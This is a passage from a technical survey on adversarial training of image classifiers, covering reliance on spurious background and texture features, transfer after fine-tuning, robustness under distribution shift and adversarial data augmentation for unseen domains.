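Under the ℓ2 attack, sharing the weight between the features lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.80. When the model uses both features, the attack has to divide its perturbation between them instead of concentrating it on one, and the length of the weight vector falls from 1 to 0.71. This benefit outweighs the small loss of accuracy. The second row shows that halving the core weight and ignoring the spurious feature also lowers the loss, but by less than sharing does.

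Sharing weight between the features does not help under the ℓ∞ attack, which can change both features by the full ε at once. The weights still add up to 1, so the attack can move the prediction just as far, and the model is less accurate. The best weights in this case are (0.5, 0), with none on the spurious feature.

In the last row, the spurious feature takes values three times as large, so a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction, and a change of size ε matters only a third as much. Sharing then gives a lower loss under ℓ∞ as well, at 0.73. A spurious feature is therefore attractive under ℓ∞ when it is large compared with both the budget and the core features. For example, an expanse of water may be large compared with the details of a bird.

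If the correlation falls to zero in a new domain, the squared error of the shared weights rises from 0.05 to 0.5, while the model that uses only the core feature still makes no errors. The attack therefore makes the less transferable model the better choice during training.

Reliance on the spurious feature also depends on the attack budget, ε. In this noiseless example, the best weight on the spurious feature under an ℓ2 attack is zero until ε exceeds about 0.35. If the target contains any noise, the best weight is nonzero however weak the ℓ2 attack is.

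Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The model relied more on the spurious features as the budget grew under ℓ2 and under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Under ℓ∞, it used them only when they had a larger scale than the core features. When the researchers disrupted the correlations at test time, models with access to all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

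The theorem assumes that the core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is a reasonable approximation for an object and its background but not for an object and its colour. The theorem also describes the loss over the whole distribution, not what a network learns from a limited sample.

### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets. An ordinary network of each size served as the baseline. As in Taori and colleagues' study, adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1% with the largest ℓ2 budget and to 54.5% with the largest ℓ∞ budget.

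To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, where noise, blur and similar corruptions affect objects and backgrounds alike, the ratio was roughly constant across all networks. On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. They attributed the difference to greater reliance on spurious features, because ObjectNet, unlike ImageNet-C, breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings.

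The ObjectNet result is suggestive, but the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy does not fully correct for lower standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues' baseline for ordinary models was a straight line in log-odds, and the ratio can change along such a line. For example, if a model with 76% standard accuracy has 32% shifted accuracy, a model with 56% standard accuracy on the same line, with a slope of 1, has only 16%. The ratio falls from 0.42 to 0.28, although both models have an effective robustness of zero. ObjectNet also changes object rotation and camera viewpoint, so a loss of accuracy on it may have causes other than the background.

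ImageNet-9 isolates the effect of the background better. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one test set and from a random class in the other. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, mainly measures the effect of a misleading background.

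Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The absolute gap may understate how much a weak network relies on backgrounds, because it has less accuracy to lose. In relative terms, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

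For Waterbirds, the pasted-bird dataset, the researchers froze each network's features, trained a new final layer on the biased training set, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the baseline's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In both tests, it grew almost steadily with the budget.

Moayeri and colleagues trained the final layer after the adversarial training, so the Waterbirds result shows which cues were easy to use in the learned features. The networks might have learned to represent backgrounds more strongly or lost the fine details that distinguish one bird from another. Either change would make the final layer depend more on the background, and the result does not distinguish between them.

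A third kind of test measured how much accuracy fell when noise covered the object compared with when it covered the background. ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object both on a dataset with 10 broad classes and on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but ℓ∞ training did so only on the 10-class dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggested that the number of classes explains the difference. Typical backgrounds differ greatly across 10 classes, so it takes a large change to make one resemble another, whereas many backgrounds are similar across 1,000 classes and a small change might be enough.

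Five other network designs, each trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, gave similar results. Wide ResNet-50s were less consistent. The one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget had an ImageNet-9 background gap 50% larger than the ordinary version's, but in some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, a reduction the theorem does not account for.

### A spurious cue can protect against attack

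Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether, conversely, a spurious feature affects robustness to attack. They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made most images from five of the classes redder and most from the other five greener. In the most biased version, 95% of images had the expected colour and 5% had the opposite one. They used ordinary training and kept the same relationship between colour and class in the test images.

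A stronger colour cue improved accuracy on unaltered images, as expected, and improved accuracy under attack even more. The accuracy gap between the most and least biased networks was up to four times as large under attack as without one. A colour shift of 0.25 is about eight times the largest ℓ∞ budget in the ImageNet tests, so an attack within that budget cannot easily erase it.

The experiment contradicts the claim that spurious features always make networks vulnerable to attack. It doesn't show that adversarial training causes reliance on colour, because none of these networks was adversarially trained. It also doesn't show that the biased networks would transfer well, because the cue was still valid at test time.

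Moayeri and colleagues obtained a similar result with a more realistic cue. They fine-tuned and tested networks on ImageNet-9 images. Backgrounds that matched the class usually improved accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy. This time most of the networks had already gone through adversarial training, and the attacks matched those used in that training.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

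Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is drawn from a Gaussian centred at yμ₁, and the spurious feature from one centred at yμ₂ with probability ζ and at −yμ₂ otherwise. The spurious feature usually agrees with the label in the training set, where ζ is above 0.5, but doesn't help predict it in the balanced test set, where ζ is 0.5.

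The key quantity is separability, which describes how easily a classifier can tell a feature's two clusters apart. For a feature with centre μ and covariance Σ, it is:

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

For a single feature with variance 1, this is μ². The core feature's separability is m₁, and the spurious feature's is m₂.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore used two stages. They fitted a linear classifier to the clean data, used it to perturb every training example once, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on the balanced test set. With a small budget of ε = 0.01, the outcome depended on the norm, the strength of the correlation and the separability:

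- When the spurious correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test set across a broad range of separabilities.
- When the correlation was strong, ℓ∞ perturbations still helped if the core feature was more separable (m₁ > m₂).
- When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable (m₂ > m₁), both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce accuracy.

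ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

A simplified version of the model, with a classifier fitted by least squares, helps to explain the pattern. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 around their centres. The core feature's average in the direction of the label is μ₁. The spurious feature's is only (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because it sometimes points the wrong way. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts the same ε from both averages, which reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. The classifier's relative weight on the spurious feature therefore falls whenever (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is less than μ₁.

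| Core centre μ₁ | Spurious centre μ₂ | ζ | Spurious average | Relative weight on the spurious feature after an ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | Rises |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.8 | Falls |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Falls |

An ℓ2 perturbation instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the spurious feature sometimes contradicts the label, it varies more within each class, and least squares gives it less weight than its average alone would justify. The perturbation therefore reduces the spurious feature proportionally less than the core feature, so the spurious feature's relative weight rises.

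These results are compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' theorem because the two models make different assumptions. In their regression model, the spurious features add nothing once the core features are known, so ordinary training ignores them and adversarial training has no reliance to reduce. In Wang and colleagues' model, the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, and the clean classifier already uses the spurious feature to correct some of the errors. An attack can then increase or decrease that reliance. Image classifiers are closer to Wang and colleagues' model, since ordinary training already leads them to use backgrounds. This might explain why ℓ∞ training appeared to help some of the Wide ResNets, although neither study measured the separability of the features those networks used.

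Wang and colleagues checked their predictions only on synthetic data with two features. Attacking at every training step gave similar results to the two-stage version, which supports the simplification for linear classifiers. They left real images to future work, partly because separability is hard to measure there. Someone deciding whether to use ℓ∞ training on chest X-rays would not know which conditions applied. The attack budget was also tiny compared with the distances between the clusters, so the results are weak evidence about strong attacks.

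### Less texture, more background

Tests on real images suggest that the kind of spurious feature matters as much as the norm. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested networks from the same published collection that Moayeri and colleagues used. One test used images with conflicting shapes and textures, which researchers also use to measure shape bias. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 17.4% of these images by shape, while adversarially trained versions classified 44.0% by shape with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 43.1% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. People averaged 77.6%.

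Adversarially trained networks can rely less on texture and more on backgrounds, because texture consists largely of fine detail that a small perturbation can disrupt, while a background usually covers a large area and survives. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the part of dataset bias that comes from spurious textures, but it may increase reliance on other spurious features that are harder to attack.

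Whether the change helps in a new domain depends on what the domain alters. These are some of Gavrikov and colleagues' results for the three ResNet-50s:

| Accuracy on | Ordinary | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
| Artistically stylised images | 34.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Rotated images | 73.9% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
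| Images with random noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Low-contrast images | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% |

Adversarial training helped when the test removed or replaced texture but kept the object's overall form. It did not help with sketches, even though they also lack photographic texture. The drop was by far the largest on low-contrast images. This may be because lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring areas, and adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small differences.

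The average is nearly unchanged because large gains and losses cancel out. A gain of about 26 points comes from the shape and texture images, on which an answer counts as correct only if it matches the shape. Without these images, the average would fall by about 3 points.

A larger attack budget does not keep improving transfer. Among the adversarially trained networks that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, those with a moderate shape bias did best, and this pattern seemed to follow the budget. The trends were similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. The choice of norm seems to affect reliance on backgrounds more than the balance between shape and texture.

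*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced *Spurious ImageNet*, a test set of unedited photographs that contain a spurious cue but not the object that usually accompanies it, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds or graffiti without freight cars. A classifier's score for each of the 100 classes is the probability that it ranks a real example of the class above a picture with only the cue. A score of 1 means it always ranks the real example higher, and 0.5 is chance.

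Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while an ordinary one scored 0.851. Part of this difference may come from the test itself. The researchers used the first adversarially trained network to find the cues and rank the candidate pictures, which puts that network at a disadvantage. They did not use the second network for this, but it may respond to similar cues. Both were also much less accurate on ImageNet, about 57% against 81% for the ordinary network, so they may have given low scores to real hummingbirds as well. Scores also vary among ordinary networks, and a larger ResNet-101 scored only 0.748.

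A further experiment suggests that general weakness is not the whole explanation. The researchers identified the part of each network's internal response that corresponded to a spurious cue for a class, and stopped it from raising the network's score for that class. This increased the two adversarially trained networks' scores to 0.763 and 0.764, and reduced their ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The ordinary ResNet-50 improved only from 0.851 to 0.860. The adversarially trained networks had therefore been relying heavily on these cues.

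Training with random noise can affect reliance on spurious features differently from training with adversarial attacks. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class. As few as one to three altered images, out of at least 50,000, could make a network associate the pattern with that class. Adding random Gaussian noise to the inputs during training weakened the association. Unlike an adversarial attack, the noise does not depend on which features the network uses, so it does not push the network to spread its reliance across more features. The patterns were rare and artificial, so the result may not extend to a background that appears in 95% of a class's images.

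The content of a perturbation matters as well as its size. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) adapted Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment to Waterbirds. Networks trained on images with ordinary adversarial perturbations relied heavily on the backgrounds, so the perturbations must have carried background information. The paper also trained networks on images altered to be plausible examples of the new class, with the new label. These networks relied more on the bird, and their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than after ordinary training on the original images.

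## Fine-tuning adversarially trained models on new tasks

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on ImageNet and often makes it rely more on backgrounds. Even so, two research groups found in 2020 that adversarially trained networks usually did as well as ordinary ones, or better, after further training on labelled images from a new task. Because this fine-tuning used images from the new task, the results do not show how the networks would do in a domain they had never seen.

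### Two ways to reuse a network

Most of the layers of an image classifier form a feature extractor f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers called features. A final linear layer then turns the features into a score for each class:

scores = W · f(x) + b

A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 rows in W, one per category. To reuse it for a task with 37 breeds of pet, researchers replace W with a new matrix of 37 rows. They can then freeze f and train only the new layer, or retrain the whole network starting from its ImageNet weights. Retraining everything takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy. Frozen features are better evidence about the original training, because the new task cannot change them.

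### The 2020 results

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried both procedures on 12 classification datasets. They used four versions of the ResNet network, which differ in depth and width, and trained each on ImageNet both normally and with a range of ℓ2 attack budgets from ε = 0.01 to 5. For each dataset, they chose the best network and budget using one set of random seeds, then averaged ten runs with different seeds. This kept lucky runs from inflating the scores. These are the results for eight of the datasets:

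| Accuracy (%) | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, adversarial | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Scenes | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |
| Textures | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
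| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |

With frozen features, the adversarially trained networks scored higher on all 12 datasets, by 0.06 to 21 points. After full retraining, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 3.0 points.

The adversarially trained networks had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers could choose a budget to suit each dataset. That is fair when labelled images from the new task are available, but researchers could not make this choice for an unseen domain.

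Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50s as the starting point for object detection (drawing a box around each object) and instance segmentation (tracing each object's outline). The best adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one in all three tests, but there were again more adversarially trained candidates, with twelve against one on the VOC detection dataset. On the larger COCO dataset, a different ordinary ResNet-50, for which the detection software's settings had originally been tuned, beat the best adversarially trained network at detection by 0.07 points.

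Among six other network designs, all trained with ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining. Salman and colleagues therefore suggested that accuracy and robustness each help a network transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy.

The detailed results for the widest network are hard to explain this way. Adversarial training with a budget of only 0.01 raised its frozen-feature accuracy from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.7% to 43.8% on aircraft. Spread evenly over an image, an attack of that size changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level (out of 255). The same budget changed the other three networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about two points at most. Perhaps the ordinary version of the widest network was a poor starting point for some unrelated reason. If so, some of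 the gaps in the table are too large, because the widest network trained with this budget had the best adversarially trained score on birds, food and scenes.

### Image resolution and the best budget

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth of that for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues proposed that the right budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in the value of one pixel, by an amount δ. An ordinary network can tell them apart however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε may not be able to if δ is less than ε. Recognising bird species would then require a smaller budget than telling ships from frogs.

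Image resolution affects how much a large perturbation budget harms transfer. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and researchers enlarge them to the 224 by 224 that ImageNet networks expect. If enlarging copies each pixel into a block of 49, a difference of δ in one original pixel becomes an ℓ2 difference of 7δ. This moves the classes further apart, so a large budget does less harm.

To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, for both training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with frozen features:

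| Accuracy (%) | Original images, ordinary | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunken images, ordinary | Shrunken images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| Birds | 48.4 | 37.1 | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.2 | 75.4 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| Scenes | 54.7 | 49.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 |

Adversarial training with ε = 3 lowered accuracy on the bird dataset by 11 points at the original resolution but raised it by 9 points when the images were shrunk. The same reversal occurred on the other datasets except CIFAR-10, whose images were already the smaller size.

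Salman and colleagues took this as support for their explanation, though not as proof. But it explains only why a large budget does less harm on small images, not why the adversarially trained network did so much better than the ordinary one. A likely reason is that ordinary networks depend on fine detail, which an enlarged 32-pixel image lacks, while adversarially trained networks have learned to manage with less of it.

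Resolution probably accounts for most of the gain with frozen features. With the best perturbation budget for each dataset, the ResNet-50 gained 15 and 21 points on the two CIFAR datasets but an average of 1.4 points on the other ten. That average slightly overstates the gain, because it compares one score from ordinary training with the best of nine from adversarial training.

### Similar gains without attacks

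If missing detail is the reason, training on blurry images without any attack should help too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* by blurring ImageNet images, or shrinking and re-enlarging them, during training. With frozen features, transfer to CIFAR-10 improved relative to ImageNet accuracy, but the networks became easier to attack.

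Xu and colleagues argued that the underlying cause is regularization, which means any restriction on the functions that training can produce. Let F be the set of feature extractors that a training method could produce. They proved that:

loss on the new task ≤ loss on the original task + d(F)

The loss on the new task assumes the best possible final layer. d(F) is the largest gap, for any extractor in F, between the lowest achievable losses on the two tasks. A stronger restriction makes F smaller, so d(F) cannot increase. Under certain conditions, adversarial training restricts F, but so do other methods. The restriction can also raise the loss on the original task, so a smaller d(F) does not guarantee better results.

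One of their experiments separated transfer from robustness. They forced the final layer to have larger weights during training, which lets the feature extractor have smaller ones. As this effect grew stronger, relative transfer improved and resistance to attack fell, with a correlation of about −0.9.

Their main measure is the change in accuracy on the new task minus the change on the original one. A network that lost ten points on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10 would therefore appear to have gained ten. But they also reported accuracy on the new task alone, and most of their methods improved it over ordinary training. Some beat adversarial training, though too much regularization lowered accuracy again. Better fine-tuning transfer therefore does not require resistance to attack.

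### Replications and failures

The other 2020 study, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues), covered 14,400 fine-tuned networks. The researchers started from four ResNet-50s and varied how many layers they retrained and how many labelled images they used. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 beat the ordinary one on all six new datasets, and its lead was largest when labelled images were scarce.

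Adversarially trained models also had a larger lead on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet. Both datasets consist of tiny images, so resolution may explain part of this result too. In a separate Caltech-101 test, the adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one after the researchers lowered the resolution or filtered out fine detail.

The two groups disagreed about CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues found that the best budget was smaller for CIFAR than for other datasets, and suggested that CIFAR is similar enough to ImageNet for fine details learned on ImageNet to remain useful. They based this finding on comparing two ℓ∞ budgets, 4/255 and 8/255. When Salman and colleagues tried the same two budgets on a ResNet-50 with frozen features, the CIFAR scores differed by less than half a point.

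Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, retrained four adversarially trained ResNet-50s for detection and segmentation, with less encouraging results. Accuracy on clean images fell as the budget rose from 0.1 to 5. This is compatible with the earlier detection results, since a small budget could help even if a large one hurts, but it makes the choice of budget important. Networks with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their accuracy when the images contained noise or blur, but their accuracy on clean images was lower to begin with.

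The design of the network sometimes mattered more than how it was trained. Yamada and Otani compared an ordinary Swin Transformer with ResNet-50s whose ImageNet training had included specially corrupted images. After full retraining for detection and segmentation, the transformer lost the smallest share of its accuracy to corruption. On CIFAR-10, the specially trained ResNets did no better than an ordinary one. The study covered only these two designs, which are too few to establish that transformers generally have this advantage.

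### Why greater reliance on backgrounds does not prevent transfer

Adversarially trained networks can do well after fine-tuning even if they rely more on backgrounds, because the labelled images from the new task determine how the final layer uses each feature.

Suppose f responds to both an animal's shape and the grass behind it, and the ImageNet classifier gives weight to both. If grass does not help predict the labels in the new task, training a new W will reduce the weight on grass. In direct transfer, W stays the same, so the classifier still uses grass to predict labels.

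If the new task's data are biased, as in Moayeri and colleagues' Waterbirds test, training does little to stop the final layer from relying on the background. Accuracy on the 12 datasets cannot reveal this reliance, because each task's training and test images come from the same collection. A model could score higher on pets by better recognizing either the animals or the rooms where people photograph them.

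### Resistance to attack on new images

A network that is more accurate on ordinary images may still lose its resistance to attack in a new domain. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this resistance in 706 networks without fine-tuning them. They used the attack each network had been trained against on 23 kinds of shifted images, comprising 15 synthetic corruptions and four natural variants each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Separately, they tested six unfamiliar attacks on the original test images, including attacks with a larger perturbation budget, a different norm, colour changes or slight spatial distortions.

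These are the average drops in accuracy under attack:

| Original training | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

Under many of the shifts, robustness on the shifted images increased linearly with robustness on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, one of the strongest networks had 70.7% accuracy under attack on the original images and 44.4% on the shifted ones. A much weaker network had 43.3% and 25.3%. Between these two networks, each extra point on the original images corresponded to about 0.7 points on the shifted ones.

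Li and colleagues called this diminishing returns because stronger networks lost more points. As a proportion, though, the stronger network kept slightly more of its robustness than the weaker one on shifted images (63% compared with 58%), but less against unfamiliar attacks (51% compared with 57%).

The straight line helps in choosing a network, but it also means most methods improve robustness on new images only by improving it on the original ones. From the line for ImageNet, Li and colleagues predicted that existing methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted images. Extra data, data augmentation and larger networks gave little or no improvement beyond the line.

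There were exceptions in both directions. One method ranked 70th on the original CIFAR-10 images but third overall on the shifted tests. Its high rank came entirely from its performance against unfamiliar attacks, since its robustness on shifted images was unremarkable. Another method lost 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9.

### Keeping the resistance after fine-tuning

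Fine-tuning can erase a network's resistance to adversarial attacks. Utrera and colleagues cite work by Shafahi and colleagues, who found that networks lost more of this resistance as more layers were retrained.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, show a similar pattern. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven of them with an ordinary supervised network. None was adversarially trained. With frozen features, the best self-supervised network averaged 40.3% under attack on new classification tasks, compared with 31.2% for the supervised one. Retraining the whole network narrowed the difference considerably. In detection, even frozen features gave no consistent advantage. The self-supervised networks scored between 13.1 and 22.0 under attack, and the supervised one 18.0.

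Another option is to use adversarial training during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this often works badly when the pretrained network is not already robust. Even with small perturbation budgets, accuracy can fall far below that of standard fine-tuning, sometimes close to chance. The attacks delay the network's adaptation to the new task until late in training. Varying the budget during fine-tuning prevented this failure and improved both accuracy and robustness.

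Adversarial pretraining takes more compute than ordinary pretraining but can make fine-tuning easier. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), changing the adversarial pretraining recipe, partly by using weaker data augmentation, raised accuracy under attack by up to 5.5% after fine-tuning on four datasets. The baseline was another adversarial recipe, so the result does not show whether these transformers would beat ordinary ones on clean images.

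### Learning a new task from examples in the input

In-context learning avoids fine-tuning. A transformer receives N labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, then predicts the input's label without changing its weights. Kumano proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) that resistance to attack can carry over to new tasks this way, at least in a simplified setting.

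Each input in the model has the form x = y · U · a, where y is a label of +1 or −1, a is a list of Gaussian features, and U is a random rotation. The rotation differs between tasks, but the features always have the same mean μ and covariance Σ. The examples are clean, but an ℓ2 attack alters the input to be classified. The attack must be smaller than the length of μ, or it could cancel the signal completely.

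The most accurate classifier under attack has these weights, before the rotation:

(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

Here τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack budget. If the features are independent, feature i gets a weight of μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where λᵢ is its variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. They are equally informative on clean data, where their weights are 0.5 and 2.5. An attack of size 0.53 gives τ = 1 and changes the best weights to 0.40 and 0.34. The classifier relies relatively less on the small, consistent feature because an attack can overwhelm it more easily.

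Kumano proved that an adversarially pretrained transformer can learn to apply this rule to a rotation it has never seen. After pretraining on T tasks, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order 1/√T + 1/N, so this bound approaches zero only as both the number of pretraining tasks and the number of examples, N, grow. With ordinary pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited data, unless Σ and μ have such simple structure that the best weights point in the same direction with and without an attack.

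The proof covers transformers that have enough layers for the complexity of the data and use linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in real transformers. The main theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. Kumano proved convergence under gradient-based training only for a two-layer version in which a single matrix is trained.

In this model, adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Ordinary prediction needs only one example to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error, but robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of features.

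Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on real images, using classes held out from pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell less, from 78.0% to 74.6%.

However, new classes are not the same as a new domain. The held-out classes came from the same image collections as the rest, so they could share the same collection biases. The theory also assumes that the examples and the input to be classified follow the same distribution. A spurious feature that predicts the examples' labels would therefore work equally well on the new input, so the transformer would not need to ignore it.

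## Training against simulated shifts

Fine-tuning needs labelled images from the new task, but a driving system that encounters fog for the first time has none. Some researchers therefore alter the training data to imitate unsampled domains, and train on both the original and altered data. They usually aim for larger changes than those in ordinary adversarial training, which are far too small to turn a summer street into a winter one.

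### A worst case over whole distributions

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single source domain with distribution P₀. They look for the model θ with the lowest loss on the worst distribution near P₀:

minimize over θ:  max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here D is a distance between distributions and ρ is the largest distance allowed (unrelated to effective robustness, which had the same symbol). The distributions within ρ of the source form the uncertainty set. If the new domain's distribution Q is in this set, the model's average loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but this guarantee does not hold if Q is outside the set.

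The choice of D determines what the set can contain. Some common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀, are infinite whenever P includes inputs that the source never produces. If such a measure is limited, the worst case can make existing kinds of example more or less common but can't add new ones, such as night scenes when the training set has only daytime streets.

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between inputs. Moving probability to a new input has a finite cost, so the set can include distributions with inputs that the source never contained. The limit ρ applies to the average cost, so with ρ = 0.5, every example can move at a cost of 0.5, or a tenth of them can move at a cost of 5 while the rest stay put.

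### Measuring distance in the network's features

Volpi and colleagues did not measure the cost in pixels, because adding colour to a greyscale picture changes many pixels without changing what it shows. They used the network's last hidden layer instead. If g(x) is the list of numbers that this layer produces for an image x, the cost of moving from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is:

½‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² if y′ = y, and infinite otherwise

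The infinite cost forbids any change of label.

Searching over all distributions within ρ is intractable, so they replaced the limit with a price γ per unit of distance. The problem then separates into one search for each example. The altered image x′ is the one that maximises:

ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ · ½‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

A high price keeps x′ close to the original, so a large γ corresponds to a small ρ. The full procedure is:

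1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps (100 in the digit experiments).
2. Draw examples from the dataset and alter each one by gradient ascent on the expression above (15 steps for digits), keeping its label.
3. Add the altered examples to the dataset alongside the originals.
4. Repeat K times. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so the data can drift further from the source.
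5. Train on the enlarged dataset.

The rule about labels keeps the label "3" on an altered image, but it cannot ensure that the image still looks like a 3.

Nor does the procedure separate core features from spurious ones. Suppose the final layer has a weight vector θⱼ for each class j and gives that class probability pⱼ. Volpi and colleagues showed that when γ is large, the search adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that is roughly proportional to:

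(1/γ) · ‖θ_y − Σⱼ pⱼθⱼ‖²

The penalty is close to zero whenever the model is confident in the correct label. A bird classifier therefore incurs almost no penalty for a confident correct answer, whether its confidence comes from the bird or from the water behind it.

### Digits and street scenes

In the first test, Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They tested it on photographed house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits over photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and handwritten digits from a postal collection (USPS). These are the accuracies with γ = 1:

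| Test set | Ordinary training | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% |

Despite the gains, the network still misclassifies two in three house numbers. On USPS, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training for all 44 combinations of γ and K.

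Volpi and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy on USPS to its similarity to MNIST. The search maximises the network's loss, so the new examples come from the edge of the uncertainty set, in the directions that increase the loss most. USPS lies near the centre, where training on these examples can reduce accuracy somewhat. SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN differ much more from MNIST, so examples near the edge prepare the network better for them.

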